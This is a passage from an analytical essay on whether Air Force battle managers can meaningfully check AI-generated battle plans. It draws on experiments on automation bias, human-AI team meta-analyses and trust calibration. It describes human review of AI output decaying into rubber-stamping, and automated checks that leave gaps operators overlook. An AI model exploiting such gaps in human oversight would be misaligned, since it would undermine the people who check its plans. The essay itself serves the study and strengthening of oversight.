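Suppose that checking one plan takes two minutes, an invented figure. By Claude's account, software in the second sprint produced ten plans in about eight seconds. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the crew took to write its three. The crew's plans may contain errors too, and checking them would take another six minutes. The total would then be 22 minutes without the software and just over 20 with it, so the software would save the crew less than two minutes, though it would also give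 them ten plans to choose from.

In the missile truck example, a battle manager who started checking ten plans at 1:40 would finish at 2:00, leaving ten minutes to get the jammer into place.

Five people could split the checks and finish in four minutes. But none of them would have read all ten plans closely enough to compare them, and four would have to stop their other work.

Battle managers are more likely to check only the top-ranked plan and move down the list if it fails. If 70% of a tool's plans are valid and failures are independent, a battle manager would check 1.4 plans on average (1 ÷ 0.7), which takes under three minutes. This finds a workable plan but relies on the software's ranking to identify the best one. If the ranking no longer suits the commander's intent, nobody will notice as long as the top plan works.

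People can also check plans faster and less carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants who were short of time prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some described staying active without thinking about the content, so a log showing that an operator opened every plan would be weak evidence that the operator had evaluated them. One participant felt obliged to use AI because others were using it, and a crew that expects the enemy to have similar tools may feel the same pressure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), putting a person in the loop is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of work is high.

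Software could do some of the checking, but it would miss anything that its rules leave out, such as the cloud in Claude's example of the infrared weapon. Operators may also trust a plan too much because it passed the checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Automatic checks are still useful because they free the person to look for omissions, but the display should list what the program did not check.

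Frost says in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Without the workload data, nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether operators used the spare attention to check the AI's plans.

### Knowledge

The tools can help operators most with forces they do not know well, but errors in those plans are also the hardest for them to see. Mucheberger had admitted lacking training in other services' systems, and several battle managers at the second sprint told DefenseScoop that including those systems was challenging. Most operators in the third sprint also faced problems they had not trained for.

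For example, software might recommend that a Navy destroyer shoot down a missile heading for an air base. An Air Force battle manager can confirm from a table that the destroyer's interceptors have the range, but may not know that the ship must keep some interceptors for its own defence. The plan would then still look sound to the battle manager.

Cropsey thinks operators can check software on narrow tasks. He also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there is a "sweet point" between the complexity of the setting, people's ability to connect inputs to outputs, and their trust in the system. Adding ships, satellites and cyber tools to the list of effectors moves a task away from that point, even if the task is still a single subfunction.

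Surprise is an unreliable sign of error. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with collaborative combat aircraft, drones that accompany crewed fighters, describes an instinct to stop whenever the machine does something unexpected, but found that such behaviour could be correct. Battle managers who reject every surprising plan will lose the unfamiliar options that make the software useful, but if they get used to surprises, they will miss some errors.

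Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows how much knowledge matters. The participants worked with an AI that was 73% accurate at both of two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

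In the bird task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the review task, they did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

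### Willingness

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A battle manager who never looks at an urgent problem because the software ranked it twentieth makes an error of omission.

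The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.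 In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But switching measures reliance, and in many of these rounds it was the right choice. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

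Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

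The cadets therefore made this mistake less than half as often, and Kahn and colleagues think that military education and AI training may explain it, although their study cannot prove that. The result is encouraging for the Air Force, but several features of the experiment probably made errors easier to resist than they would be in a sprint:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the DASH tools present a finished plan.
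- Identifying an aircraft means comparing a few features with a guide, and a plan can fail because of one wrong fact among dozens.
- About half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation, so a tool that is right 97% of the time may invite less scrutiny.
- The design could not measure errors of omission.

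The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they called it still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in real life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An official statement that a tool is 97% valid might have the same effect on a crew, even in conditions where nobody had tested the tool.

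Cadets and the public rejected correct recommendations at similar rates, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures may overstate their distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have seen in total (236 × 5 × 4/9). If the count covers all of those rounds, it includes many in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

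### Whether a team beats its better member

Frost predicted in the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform both people and machines working alone. Research so far supports half of that prediction. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

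When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). That second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

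In the third sprint, the best tool scored 97% and people scored 48%. Human-machine teams usually do worse than the machine alone when the machine outperforms people. To illustrate why with invented error rates, suppose an operator checks one plan per problem, catches 80% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. After rejecting a plan, the operator either writes a replacement, which is valid 48% of the time, or uses the tool's next plan without checking it.

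| Tool's own validity | Operator writes the replacement | Operator takes the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 97% | 93% | 99% |

When the same operator writes replacements for rejected plans, results improve with the weaker tool but get worse with the stronger one, because four out of five of the plans rejected from the stronger tool were good. Taking the tool's next plan instead works better in both cases, but only if the tool's errors are independent. If all its plans for a problem succeed or fail together, the figures in the last column drop back to 70% and 97%.

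Frost's prediction is therefore more plausible for tools like the 70% one from the second sprint than for the best one from the third. The averages also combine experiments with widely varying results, and few of the tasks resembled battle planning. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better on tasks that involved creating something than on choosing from fixed options, although the gain (g = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Battle managers do some creative work when they edit a plan, whereas picking from a ranked list is mostly choosing.

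Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people alone can be the right comparison where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation. By that standard, a team that scores 93% where people alone score 48% is a success. But the Air Force would still need to know that human checking lowered the score by four points, and whether it prevented the worst errors.

### Rising trust in the third sprint

Henley reports that operators' trust in the tools "steadily increased" during the third sprint. Nguyen, the battle manager who called some of the plans "about 80% solutions", was sceptical at first because of "how difficult and nuanced" building a course of action can be. She came to find the tools easy to use and time-saving, and the partial solutions increased her trust because they gave her a starting point.

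Her account is somewhat reassuring, because she noticed that the plans were incomplete and intended to finish them herself. But an 80% solution is safe only if the operator can tell what is missing. An operator can easily correct a plan that has no tanker, but may miss a tanker's wrong fuel figure in a plan that looks complete.

Trust is well placed when it matches a tool's reliability, but the release gives no measure of operators' trust or the tools' accuracy. The Air Force could test whether the trust was well placed by comparing how often operators accepted valid and invalid plans in each week. If they accepted 60% of the valid plans and 30% of the invalid ones in the first week, then 90% and 10% in the second, they learned to tell the two apart. If the second week's figures were 90% and 60%, they only became more willing to accept plans, though they would report more trust in either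 case.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues asked people to evaluate plans from a language model and from conventional planning software. Trust depended most on whether a plan was correct. Letting the language model refine its plans showed potential to raise trust, but it did not make people significantly better at judging them. Something similar may have happened in Las Vegas, where developers kept adjusting the tools in response to operators' comments.

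Two weeks is also a short time to judge from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that commanders and operators need training and experience to develop an appropriate level of trust in an AI model's inputs, process and outputs.

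### Designs that help people catch errors

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations led people to say yes on weaker evidence, while people who saw no recommendation kept demanding the same strong evidence. Overall performance was the same, so a single score would have hidden the change. In battle planning, this shift could mean rejecting fewer good plans but accepting more bad ones, which is a poor exchange if a bad plan can kill civilians. One option is to have battle managers form a view before they see the software's ranked list, by naming the likely effector and the main risk, which might take 15 seconds.

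Another approach is to ask people about parts of a plan. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI help on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. Showing people its top two answers helped on the 46 questions that the AI got right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong, which counts against ranked lists. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same pattern. A battle manager might be asked whether there is cloud over the target or whether a tanker has landed, and the software could drop any plan that conflicts with the answers.

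*AutoAnalysis* also finds that teams did better when people and AI divided the work, but its researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but larger gains over people alone in the 2026 data when the AI explained itself. Chen and colleagues found that explanations helped people judge plans more accurately, the result closest to the battle manager's task. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that concludes that designs work best when they push people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

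According to research summarised in *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026), deliberate friction, such as a required pause or question before approval, encourages people to think harder about an AI's output. Many such measures assume that users know when a task exceeds their expertise. The software could instead require a second opinion whenever a plan uses a system outside the operator's training, but this would delay the plans that the operator could not have written alone.

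The software could also vary how much authority it takes. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a system that attaches a confidence level to each recommendation and hands control back to people as uncertainty grows. Maathuis and Cools tested it only in a computer simulation with no human participants. In the simulated strike, simulated trust collapsed under high uncertainty faster than the system could reduce the machine's authority. Displaying confidence levels made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either.

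*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with plans that instructors know to be wrong, but it presents this as good practice and reports no experiment. Instructors could directly measure how well operators catch errors by hiding 20 flawed plans among 200 and counting how many each operator rejects. The book also recommends making sure that overseers know they may override the system and that doing so does not harm their careers. A squadron that judges its battle managers by the number of taskings they complete would give them a reason to approve any plan the system produces.
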